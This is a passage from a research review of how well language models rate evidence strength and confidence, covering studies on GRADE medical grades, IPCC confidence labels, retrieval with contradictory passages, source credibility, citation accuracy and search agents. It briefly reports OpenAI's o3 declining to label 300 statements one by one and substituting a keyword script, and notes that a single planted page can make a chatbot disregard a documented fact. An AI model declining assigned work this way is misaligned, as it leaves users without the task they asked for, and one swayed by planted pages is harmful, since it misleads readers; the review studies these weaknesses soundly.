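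A match of 94% shows that the best current models can state an evidence-related grade accurately. They may have recalled the grades rather than worked them out, because the task force publishes its grades and many other websites repeat them. In one reply reprinted in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recommends syphilis screening in pregnancy and mentions that the task force gives it an "A". To separate memory from judgment, researchers could ask models for grades shortly before the task force publishes them, or compare models' accuracy on old recommendations with their accuracy on ones that changed after their training ended.

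The models made most of their errors on recommendations graded I (insufficient evidence). They had the same weakness when simulated patients asked for advice in ordinary language. In 2026, another model judged that their advice agreed with the task force in 93% of cases graded A but only 41% of cases graded I. So when experts have found the evidence insufficient, chatbots often fail to convey this. General caution did not help convey it, because most replies were cautious whatever the official grade. The judging model classed 98% of replies in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or telling the patient to seek more information.

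### Climate statements with hidden labels

Reports by the UN climate panel, the IPCC, contain thousands of sentences that end with a confidence level in brackets. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collects 8,094 such statements from the panel's sixth assessment report. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the same team hid the labels of 300 statements and asked newer models to rate each one low, medium, high or very high. The models had to predict the IPCC authors' confidence rather than give their own.

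| Grader | Matched the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | 0.857 |
| RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on other statements | 53.7% | 0.383 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 0.316 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0% | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 0.253 |
| Keyword script written by o3 | 40.7% | 0.209 |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% | 0.149 |
| Gemma 7B | 33.4% | 0.112 |

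Lacombe and colleagues take 25% as the agreement expected by chance, since there are four labels. For Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, this gives:

kappa = (0.487 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.237 ÷ 0.75 = 0.316

The model's agreement with the experts was therefore a little under a third of the way from guessing to full agreement. The 25% chance rate is exact if the four labels are equally common in the test set. Otherwise, the chance rate also depends on how often the model uses each label, as in the worked example of kappa with 200 answers.

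With 300 statements, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score runs from about 43% to 54%. GPT-4o's score falls within that range and the trained classifier's barely does, so the order of the three is uncertain. The human score is even less reliable, because it comes from three college-educated people who did the task while the team was finalising the test set. Nobody has measured how well climate scientists would do, and they might also find it hard to guess a label from one sentence.

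Some of the models' success probably comes from wording, as with the clinical claims. OpenAI's o3 declined to label 300 statements one by one and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program rated sentences containing "very likely" as high, "suggest" as medium and "unlikely" as low, and it matched the experts more often than the three people did. This makes sense because IPCC authors normally need high confidence before they state a likelihood. A description of the dataset, *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, warns that models may use such cues. It also notes that models generally did better on reports published before their training data ended, which suggests that memory helps as well.

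### Overrating and longer reasoning

Most models rated statements higher than the experts did. Lacombe and colleagues counted low as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, then subtracted the experts' average from each model's. The difference was 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.28 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Llama 3 70B and almost zero for Llama 3 8B.

The team adds that models especially overrated low and medium statements. Part of this is unavoidable, because a mistake on a "low" statement can only be too high and one on a "very high" statement can only be too low. The averages are better evidence of overrating, since errors in opposite directions would cancel out. Overrating matters most to readers at the bottom of the scale, where changing "low" to "medium" or "high" removes the warning.

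The team then varied how much text Gemini 2.5 Flash could write to itself before it answered, measured in tokens (word fragments). With no reasoning, its labels were on average 6% above the experts'. With 384 tokens, they were 21% above. Accuracy rose at first and then fell:

| Reasoning allowed | Matched the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Best setting, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
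| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens, the maximum | 41.7% |

The best and worst settings differ by only 28 statements out of 300, and the maximum reasoning setting did exactly as well as no reasoning. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that more reasoning consistently makes calibration worse, though they suggest that a moderate amount can increase overrating.

A second dataset gave a similar result. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence, into groups ranging from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reproduce the group for items from a list of 1,053. It chose the agency's group for 66.9% of items without reasoning, and for about 62% with either a little reasoning or the maximum. On average, its ratings were 16% above the agency's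 without reasoning and 36% above with 320 tokens of reasoning. The agency's list is public, so the model may have memorized many of the answers, and reasoning may have led it away from them. These results come from one model, and others may behave differently.

### Whether the search found the label

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% (146 correct labels) to 89.3% (268). Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is access to the right evidence, and that models with that evidence nearly always choose the right label.

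A simpler explanation is that a web search can find the label itself. *ClimateX* draws its statements from IPCC report sentences that end with a confidence level. The reports are free to read online, so a search for a statement can find the page where the label appears right after it. The dataset card describes the statements as "extracted or paraphrased", so some may not match the reports word for word, but a search engine can usually find the original from a close paraphrase.

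The paper does not rule out that the models found the reports during the test. It describes no attempt to keep the reports out of the search results and no check of the pages the models retrieved. Its limitations section discusses whether models saw the reports in training, but not whether they found them during the test.

Two results make copying more likely. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 88.3% with search, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, as expected if both only had to read a label. The kappa of 0.857 is also much higher than independent experts tend to reach. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, two trained reviewers grading the same medical evidence reached 0.56. The scales and subjects differ, but it would be surprising if a model that weighed the research itself agreed with climate scientists much more closely than those reviewers agreed with each other.

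A model that looks up the IPCC's confidence level works well for a user who wants to know it. But the 89.3% doesn't show how well a model would grade a claim that no expert body has graded yet. To test that, researchers would need to block every page that contains the statement, or use conclusions from a report that is not yet public.

### Grading research that the model can read

*Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 612 conclusions from the same IPCC report. The models saw each conclusion and the paragraphs of evidence leading up to it, but not its confidence level. The evidence was on average about 27 times as long as the conclusion. The models chose between low, medium and high, since the other two levels were too rare. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, were about 8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, which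 doesn't. Reasoning may help more when a model has evidence to reason about than when it has only one sentence.

To check whether the models were remembering the report, Lu also gave them the conclusion and the name of its section without the evidence. Lu concludes from the comparison that the models were not just relying on memory, but concedes that it may have played a part. The task is also easier than the IPCC's own, because the evidence paragraphs are summaries by the experts who chose the label, and phrases such as "some studies find" hint at how firm the conclusion will be.

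In medicine, most of this work covers single steps of GRADE, such as judging a trial's risk of bias. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) compared ratings of the same trials by o3 and two groups of people. The median weighted kappa was 0.33 between o3 and one group, 0.14 between o3 and the other, and 0.28 between the two groups. The model agreed with one group slightly more than the two groups agreed with each other, but agreement was low in all three comparisons.

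Other studies report higher agreement. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), the models' overall ratings matched those in Cochrane reviews in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and in 70% for the effect of sticking to it. Models seem to agree with experts more on simple questions. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* (2025) used a yes/no checklist for the quality of systematic reviews, and its best model had a kappa above 0.60 on every item. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts' consensus more closely than the experts agreed with one another.

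### Tools that automate GRADE

A full GRADE rating combines several such judgments, so errors add up. URSE, a program described in *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), applies an adapted version of GRADE by fixed rules. For example, it judges imprecision from the number of participants. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its final grade matched the human one in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy on the separate parts was much higher for three of the four:

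| Part of the rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quality of the review's methods | 98% |
| Imprecision | 97% |
| Inconsistency between studies | 90% |
| Risk of bias | 73% |

If errors in the four parts were independent, URSE would get all four right in 62% of cases (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73), close to its actual score. The match may be partly luck, because two errors can cancel out and human graders also consider things the program leaves out. Still, the calculation suggests that the best way to make the final grade more accurate would be to improve the ratings of risk of bias, which people also disagree on. The paper advises against full automation because GRADE depends on judgment and context.

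The group that maintains GRADE is developing an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it follows explicit decision rules for each part of the rating and leaves a person in charge. The group is still evaluating the first version, has not published figures for its agreement with human reviewers, and plans to add generative AI later. The group behind Core GRADE, the simplified rules, is preparing its own AI instrument, but writes on the website of the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, that AI can't yet replace the deliberation that grading requires. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026) found twelve tools in a search up to February 2025, and half were experimental and needed human oversight.

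In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing treatment guidelines, two AI agents rate the certainty of the evidence separately, and a human expert settles any disagreement. This catches errors that only one agent makes. But if both agents give the same wrong grade, perhaps because both tend to overrate weak evidence, no expert sees it.

### Rating an answer of the model's own

A model that grades a supplied set of trials is given the claim and the relevant studies. A chatbot that answers a question and adds "Evidence: high" has to produce the claim, recall or find the research, and match the two. It can fail at any of these steps even if it would grade a supplied set of trials perfectly.

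A model could give a real evidence grade for the wrong outcome. For compression stockings on long flights, a Cochrane review graded the evidence high for preventing clots without symptoms but low for reducing swelling. A chatbot asked whether stockings prevent swelling might answer yes and report the "high" grade for clots. None of the tests described here would detect this mistake, because the researchers chose the claims in all of them.

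To measure it, researchers would have to let models answer freely, split each answer into separate claims, and have reviewers grade the evidence for each claim without seeing the model's label. This would take a lot of work, because a careful GRADE rating is slow and needs at least two reviewers. A quicker version could use questions that existing Cochrane reviews already answer and block the models' access to those reviews. It should include questions whose outcomes have different grades, like the stockings question, so that a model can't score well by remembering one grade per treatment.

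## Experiments that change what the model retrieves

Researchers can also change the evidence and check whether the rating changes with it. Suppose a model finds a state government page that gives New York State 62 counties, answers "62" and rates the evidence "high". A rating of retrieval support should then respond to changes in the retrieved text as follows:

| Change to the retrieved text | What the rating should do |
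|---|---|
| Replace the page with one on another subject | Fall |
| Keep the page and add one on another subject | Stay the same |
| Keep the page and add one that gives 72 | Fall |
| Move the same wording to an anonymous forum post | Stay the same, while a rating of source quality should fall |

A rating of correctness is harder to predict, because a model that learned the number 62 in training could reasonably stay confident in all four cases.

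### Adding irrelevant and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and two DeepSeek reasoning models built on Llama and Qwen. The models answered 2,550 questions from four public sets and gave a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer.

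In the first part, a search program supplied three Wikipedia passages per question. The average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. The average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, so the confidence figures were a weak guide to which answers were right.

These small models were already badly overconfident without retrieval, so retrieval did not cause all of this error. On average, retrieval helped: the models' average ECE was 0.54 to 0.68 without passages and 0.42 to 0.55 for the same prompt with passages.

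To find out which passages do the damage, Liu and colleagues sorted them into four kinds:

- gold passages, which support the right answer
- counterfactual passages, which support a wrong answer
- relevant passages, which are on the right subject but don't contain the answer
- irrelevant passages, which are about something else

They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages of the last three kinds for each question. In the gold-only condition, the model received only the gold passage. In the gold-plus-noise condition, it also received two passages of one other kind. The table gives results for two of the models, averaged over the four question sets and three positions for the gold passage.

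| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | DeepSeek (Llama) 8B: ECE | DeepSeek (Llama) 8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Gold and two relevant | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most harm. The models gave many more wrong answers, but their average confidence stayed about the same as with the gold passage alone. Confidence should have fallen whether it was meant to reflect correctness or retrieval support, because two of the three passages now contradicted the third. It also no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

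In one example, the question was which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The answer was Rigel VII in the gold passage, and Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8 in the counterfactual ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered Omicron Persei 8 with a stated confidence of 80%, even though its response included a note that the passages disagreed.

Adding irrelevant and relevant passages had a smaller effect, but it raised the models' average confidence even though the passages gave the answer no further support. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of more text makes the models overconfident.

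The team also gave Llama 3.1 8B only counterfactual passages. Its ECE rose to 0.78, which means it was highly confident and nearly always wrong. Its confidence was a very poor rating of correctness but may have been an accurate rating of retrieval support, since every passage backed a wrong answer, much as the planted blog post backed the chatbots' answers about hot dogs.

### Whether to fall back on memory

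Liu and colleagues propose three rules that a model's confidence should follow. In their rules, f(q, P) is the answer and confidence a model gives to question q with passages P, and f(q, ∅) is what it gives with no passages.

- **Conflict independence:** if any passage is counterfactual, f(q, P) should be about the same as f(q, ∅).
- **Noise invariance:** removing the irrelevant passages from P should leave f(q, P) about the same.
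- **Parametric fallback:** if no passage contains the answer, f(q, P) should be about the same as f(q, ∅).

It is hard to dispute noise invariance, the rule that irrelevant passages shouldn't change a rating. Parametric fallback, the rule that a model should rely on its own knowledge when the search finds nothing useful, makes sense if the rating measures how likely the answer is to be correct. But a reader who takes the rating as a description of the evidence would want to know that the search found nothing useful.

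Conflict independence is much more doubtful, because what a model learned in training may be out of date. If last year's article names one chief executive and this year's names another, the model's memory will probably match the older article. The rule also lets one false page cancel any number of good ones, so anyone could make a chatbot disregard a well-documented fact by getting a single contradictory page into its search results. Under the rule, a model that is 95% confident from memory should also state 95% when its sources conflict, which hides the conflict from the reader.

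Liu and colleagues accept that a contradictory passage may be right and that the model's memory may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious way to improve calibration when a model can't tell which passage to trust. That is reasonable for their experiment, where the passages give few clues about their reliability, but real web pages often have dates and publishers. The team also argues that the fallback doesn't reduce accuracy. After training on the three rules, three models gained between 1 and 2 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost about 5.

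An alternative is to keep the conflict visible. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system in which a small model reads each passage, finds the answer that the passage supports, and scores that support. The system then answers directly, explains the disagreement, or declines to answer, depending on how much uncertainty remains.

The calculation starts by turning a passage's scores into shares. If there are M possible answers and their scores add up to E, an answer with score e gets a share of e ÷ (E + M), and the remaining M ÷ (E + M) is uncommitted. Suppose the possible answers are 62 and 72 counties, and the passage's scores are 8 for 62 and 0 for 72. The share for 62 is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8, and 0.2 is uncommitted.

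To combine two passages, the system multiplies each share from one by each share from the other. If both shares support the same answer, or one is uncommitted, the product goes to that answer. If both are uncommitted, it stays uncommitted. At the most cautious setting, the product of two conflicting shares also becomes uncommitted. This is what happens when a second passage joins the first, assuming that any passage with an answer scores 8 for it:

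| Second passage | Share for 62 | Share for 72 | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Supports 62 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Irrelevant | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Supports 72 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

A rating of retrieval support should behave this way. The older standard formula discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the last row would become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and most of the uncertainty would seem to disappear.

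Hossain and colleagues estimate that, on ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark, the system gave unsupported answers in 34.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% for an existing method that checks and corrects poor retrieval. The system resolved conflicts in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the existing method, and its ECE was 0.122. However, the arithmetic depends on the small model's scores, so if that model scores a hoax highly, the system will still give a confident answer.

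### What the fine-tuning gained

Liu and colleagues used their three rules to train the four models. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of several thousand questions, judging every passage before answering. The team discarded responses that misjudged a passage or ignored the rules. For each question, it then kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. That left 1,945 examples per model for further training.

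The table compares the untrained models, the same models with the rules in their prompt, and the trained models:

| Model | ECE: untrained | ECE: rules in prompt | ECE: trained | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek (Llama) 8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
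| DeepSeek (Qwen) 7B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Training reduced the average ECE by 0.109, which the paper gives as 10.9%. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, achieved about half of that reduction. With five passages instead of three, on two question sets not used in training, the reduction was 0.080. It was larger with ordinary Wikipedia search, so the benefit wasn't limited to passages that Gemini had written. With one of the two search methods, the average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

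The reasoning about passages seems to matter, because average ECE did not improve when the team trained the models on the same answers and confidence figures without it. On the *Simpsons* question, the trained Llama model went through the passages one by one, judged them unreliable, and gave 10% confidence.

Even after training, every model's average ECE was above 0.25, a level Liu and colleagues consider unsatisfactory. They tested no large or proprietary models, so a frontier model might handle contradictory passages much better.

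### Showing a model altered confidence scores

A model's input can also contain confidence figures, for example when one AI system passes its findings to another. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such figures affect the answer, using multiple-choice questions on subjects such as health, science and programming. They compared eight retrieval methods, nearly all with Llama 3.1 8B.

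The researchers measured certainty from the token probabilities for the answer options, not from what the model wrote. Using questions with known answers, they set a probability threshold for putting an option on a shortlist, so that the shortlist would include the right answer at a chosen rate. They then applied the same threshold to new questions. A longer shortlist means the model is less certain.

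In one test, the model answered a question and then received it again, along with its own confidence score for each option. Accuracy hardly changed for most retrieval methods. In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the highest confidence score with a lower one and kept the question, options and documents the same. Accuracy and certainty then fell for most of the methods.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these systems struggle to prioritize retrieved evidence over misleading confidence signals. A milder reading is that the model had some reason to give the scores weight, because the prompt presented them as its own. Either way, a confidence rating included in the input can influence later answers, so a mistaken "high" from one system could mislead the next.

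The team also added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each method had retrieved. On two of three datasets, accuracy and certainty fell with most methods. Both changed little on the third, a set of programming questions that the model already answered well from memory. This seems to contradict the NOVA experiment, where confidence rose with irrelevant passages. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B, so the model doesn't explain the difference. Irrelevant documents may lower token probabilities without lowering the confidence that a model states, but the two experiments also used different questions and documents.

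Good evidence didn't always raise the model's certainty. On health questions it had answered wrongly from memory, retrieval improved its accuracy but left its uncertainty about the same.

### Credible and less credible sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) changed the quality of a source while keeping its text the same, which none of the experiments above does. They tested 13 open models with pairs of tables they wrote about invented people, buildings, products and so on. The tables in each pair conflicted on one detail, such as a person's nationality. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't know which one had the better record.

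The team first measured the probability that a model gave to each answer when neither table had a source. It then attributed one table to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and measured the change:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

For example, if the probability of the registry's answer rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference for the registry is 0.15. The team presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favour answers in certain positions.

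The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, although a popular source is not necessarily accurate.

However, Schuster and colleagues could reverse these preferences just by repeating the less credible source's information. Web searches often return many copies of one story, so a model could give more weight to a repeated rumour than to a single official record. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

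The team also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one shown in the model's answers to questions, but stronger. In 38, the two preferences were in opposite directions. So a model's stated preference usually, but not always, indicates which source it favors when answering questions.

A claim's source also affects how models respond to it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presented the same false claim as coming from different sources. The claim changed models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief. It was particularly influential when presented as the official output of a lookup tool. Search results reach a model through a similar channel, which may make a poor page look more trustworthy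 than if a user had pasted it in.

No published study appears to directly test whether models' high, medium and low evidence labels track source quality. Schuster and colleagues measured which of two claims a model prefers, but a model could always prefer the claim from the better source and still write "high" when its only source is a forum post. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes closer. It compares models' confidence after they see evidence from a credible source with their confidence after evidence from an anonymous post or an individual. However, it measures numerical confidence in the answer rather than a label for the evidence.

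For a direct test, researchers could show a model the same passage attributed to either a health agency or an anonymous forum, and ask it to rate the source and the answer separately. They could also state each source's past accuracy, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* does with lines such as "This source has been correct on 70% of previous questions". They could then check the model's rating of the source against that number.

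These experiments would need to allow for ratings that can't reflect a change in the evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which examines how models revise probabilities, points out that if a model already states 100%, supporting information can't raise the figure. Coarse labels hide more changes, because a fall from 95% to 85% may leave the label at "high". Researchers should therefore collect percentages alongside the labels.

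### Whether cited pages support the claims

A citation is a simpler sign than a rating that retrieved sources support a claim, and readers can check it. Several audits of deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, have found frequent citation errors, as did the study by Seo and colleagues.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) examined chatbots with web search and deep research agents, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. On debate questions, the systems often gave one-sided, very confident answers, and many of their statements were unsupported by the sources they listed. The deep research versions were less overconfident but still one-sided.

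*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked whether each link from 14 models worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. The models did worst on the third check. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right subject could therefore easily conclude that the claim is well supported when it isn't.

According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy in an earlier benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These figures depend on the questions and on what each team counts as support, so they don't reliably rank the systems.

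The same paper found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that models cite are fabricated. An auditor who checks only whether citations support their claims can miss this. If 13% of the addresses don't exist and the auditor leaves them out, they might report that 90% of the remaining citations support their claims, when only 78% of all the citations are sound (0.87 × 0.90).

If a fifth or more of citations fail, a rating that identified the failures would save readers a lot of checking. But the audits measure only how often citations fail, so they don't show whether models rate the failing ones lower. *DeepTRACE* scores both how confident answers are and how well the sources support them, but its main findings don't establish whether the more confident statements are better supported.

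### Confidence in search agents

Search should make a model more confident when it finds good evidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked whether search also raises confidence in wrong answers. They compared a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, in three set-ups: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use one. For factual questions the tool was web search, and for mathematics it was a program that runs code. They looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

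| Questions | Tool | Confidence: no tool | Confidence: instructed | Confidence: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback from each tool, since a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas code produces a definite result that can expose a mistake. This is plausible, but the tools were also tested on different subjects and with different training. To isolate the effect of the tools, researchers would need to give a model both tools for the same questions.

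Larger agents are also overconfident, but their confidence can still rank their answers well. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find on the web. When the models stated 90–94% confidence, they were right at most 53% of the time. But below 70% they were almost never right, and above 95% they were right more than twice as often as they were overall. The researchers told the models to assume every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one, which may have raised their confidence.

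Ou and colleagues used this pattern to decide when an agent should try again. The agent made up to ten attempts, stopping once its confidence reached a threshold they had set on other questions. In the best version, gpt-oss-120b was right on 54.5% of the BrowseComp questions after an average of 3.9 attempts, compared with 33.8% for a single attempt and 47.5% for a majority vote among ten. A developer could set the cut-off for "high" in the same way, and for these agents it would have to be around 95%.

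The evidence on frontier models is less clear. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 783 factual questions, with and without web search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8%, and its ECE from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale concludes that search makes the models systematically overconfident.

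The figures don't support that conclusion. With search, GPT-5 was wrong 9.3% of the time, so even if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been 0.093. Overconfidence alone therefore can't produce an ECE of 0.17, and the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same problem. The paper also reports that GPT-5 was right on 75.5% of the questions without search, but its counts of right and wrong answers imply at most 47%.

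Kale's error analysis is more useful. Two people read samples of wrong answers models gave after searching and identified what had gone wrong. On questions about recent events, poor or outdated sources accounted for at least 40% of each model's errors. A rating that reflected source quality could have warned readers about many of these errors. Far fewer errors came from models finding the right information but failing to use it.

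The number of searches might also help identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. On the 783 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 84% of the time after one search and 52% after two. Models tend to search again when a question is hard, so the second search probably didn't cause the errors.

Newer models still make confident mistakes on difficult searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored best but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly. Calibration errors were high for all the models, though some omitted the required confidence figure, which makes the results less precise. *DualStake* (2026) notes that deep research agents' confidence has been studied relatively little, and that existing work mostly considers the final figure, not how certainty changes from one search to the next.

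*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six AI companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. On questions where the evidence was buried, the agents stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%), and less than 50% in 15. The agents routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence and were right much less often than that. The wrong answers alone wouldn't show poor calibration, because a well-calibrated model can also be confident in answers that turn out to be wrong.

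GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a label based on those figures would nearly always be "high". Fable 5's confidence figures covered a wider range, so labels based on them could vary more.

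## Stated confidence compared with internal signals and later choices

Stated confidence often tracks correctness only weakly, and it can stay high when the retrieved sources conflict. It may still track other things, such as whether the model keeps its answer when allowed to withdraw it. Researchers have compared ratings with these later decisions, with token probabilities and with activity inside the model. Nearly all of these comparisons used questions without documents, so the ratings concern correctness, not source quality or retrieval support.

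### Ratings and the decision to withdraw an answer

Kumaran (2026) makes the most direct comparison, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first stage, a model answers a question. In a separate prompt, it then sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second stage, the model sees the question and answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know". The first-stage prompts don't mention this choice.

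Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones, and how well the same ratings separate answers the model keeps from answers it withdraws.

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Four models that answered without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B) took two multiple-choice tests, which makes eight combinations:

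| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Percentage | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

In every combination, the phrases were better at predicting whether the model would withdraw its answer than whether the answer was right. Token probabilities usually predicted the two about equally well. Every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the decisions were somewhat related to correctness.

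Token probabilities may not always be the better signal, despite their higher AUROCs. Multiple-choice tests suit them because the whole answer is a single token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better can depend on the choice of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

### Whether an honest estimate could produce the gap

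A gap between the AUROCs for decisions and correctness can appear even if a rating reflects only correctness. In the earlier example, a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 for correctness. If the model withdraws every answer it rates below 50%, the rating determines the decision, so the AUROC for the decision is 1. The gap of 0.17 is close to the average of 0.16 across all of Kumaran's experiments.

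Kumaran addresses this explanation by removing the part of each rating that token probability predicts. For each model and test, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts ratings from token probabilities, then subtracts the predicted rating from the actual one. If an answer has a rating of 0.85 and the line predicts 0.70, the remainder is 0.15. Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainders would be noise and predict nothing.

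After Kumaran removed the token probabilities from the phrase ratings, the remainders predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (median 0.49, range 0.40 to 0.58). When Kumaran instead removed the ratings from the token probabilities, the remainders predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that a rating partly measures readiness to commit, separate from any evidence that the answer is right.

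The check shows that ratings are more than a poor copy of token probabilities. It is weaker evidence of a separate readiness to commit, because a mistaken judgment of correctness could affect both the rating and the decision. A student who misremembers a date will rate the answer highly and also hand it in, so the rating is linked to the decision but not to the truth, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The rating and decision prompts are also similar, since both show the model its earlier answer, whereas the token probability is taken as the model answers.

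On either interpretation, a high rating is better evidence that the model would keep its answer than that the answer is right.

The gap also appeared in four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on. They took four tests, including a very hard one with free-form answers. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. Removing token probabilities is a less decisive check for these models because, after a long chain of reasoning, the final token is often almost certain whether or not the answer is right, so its probability carries less information about correctness. In four of the seven combinations that had both signals, ratings predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

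### Predicting and shifting the decision from inside the model

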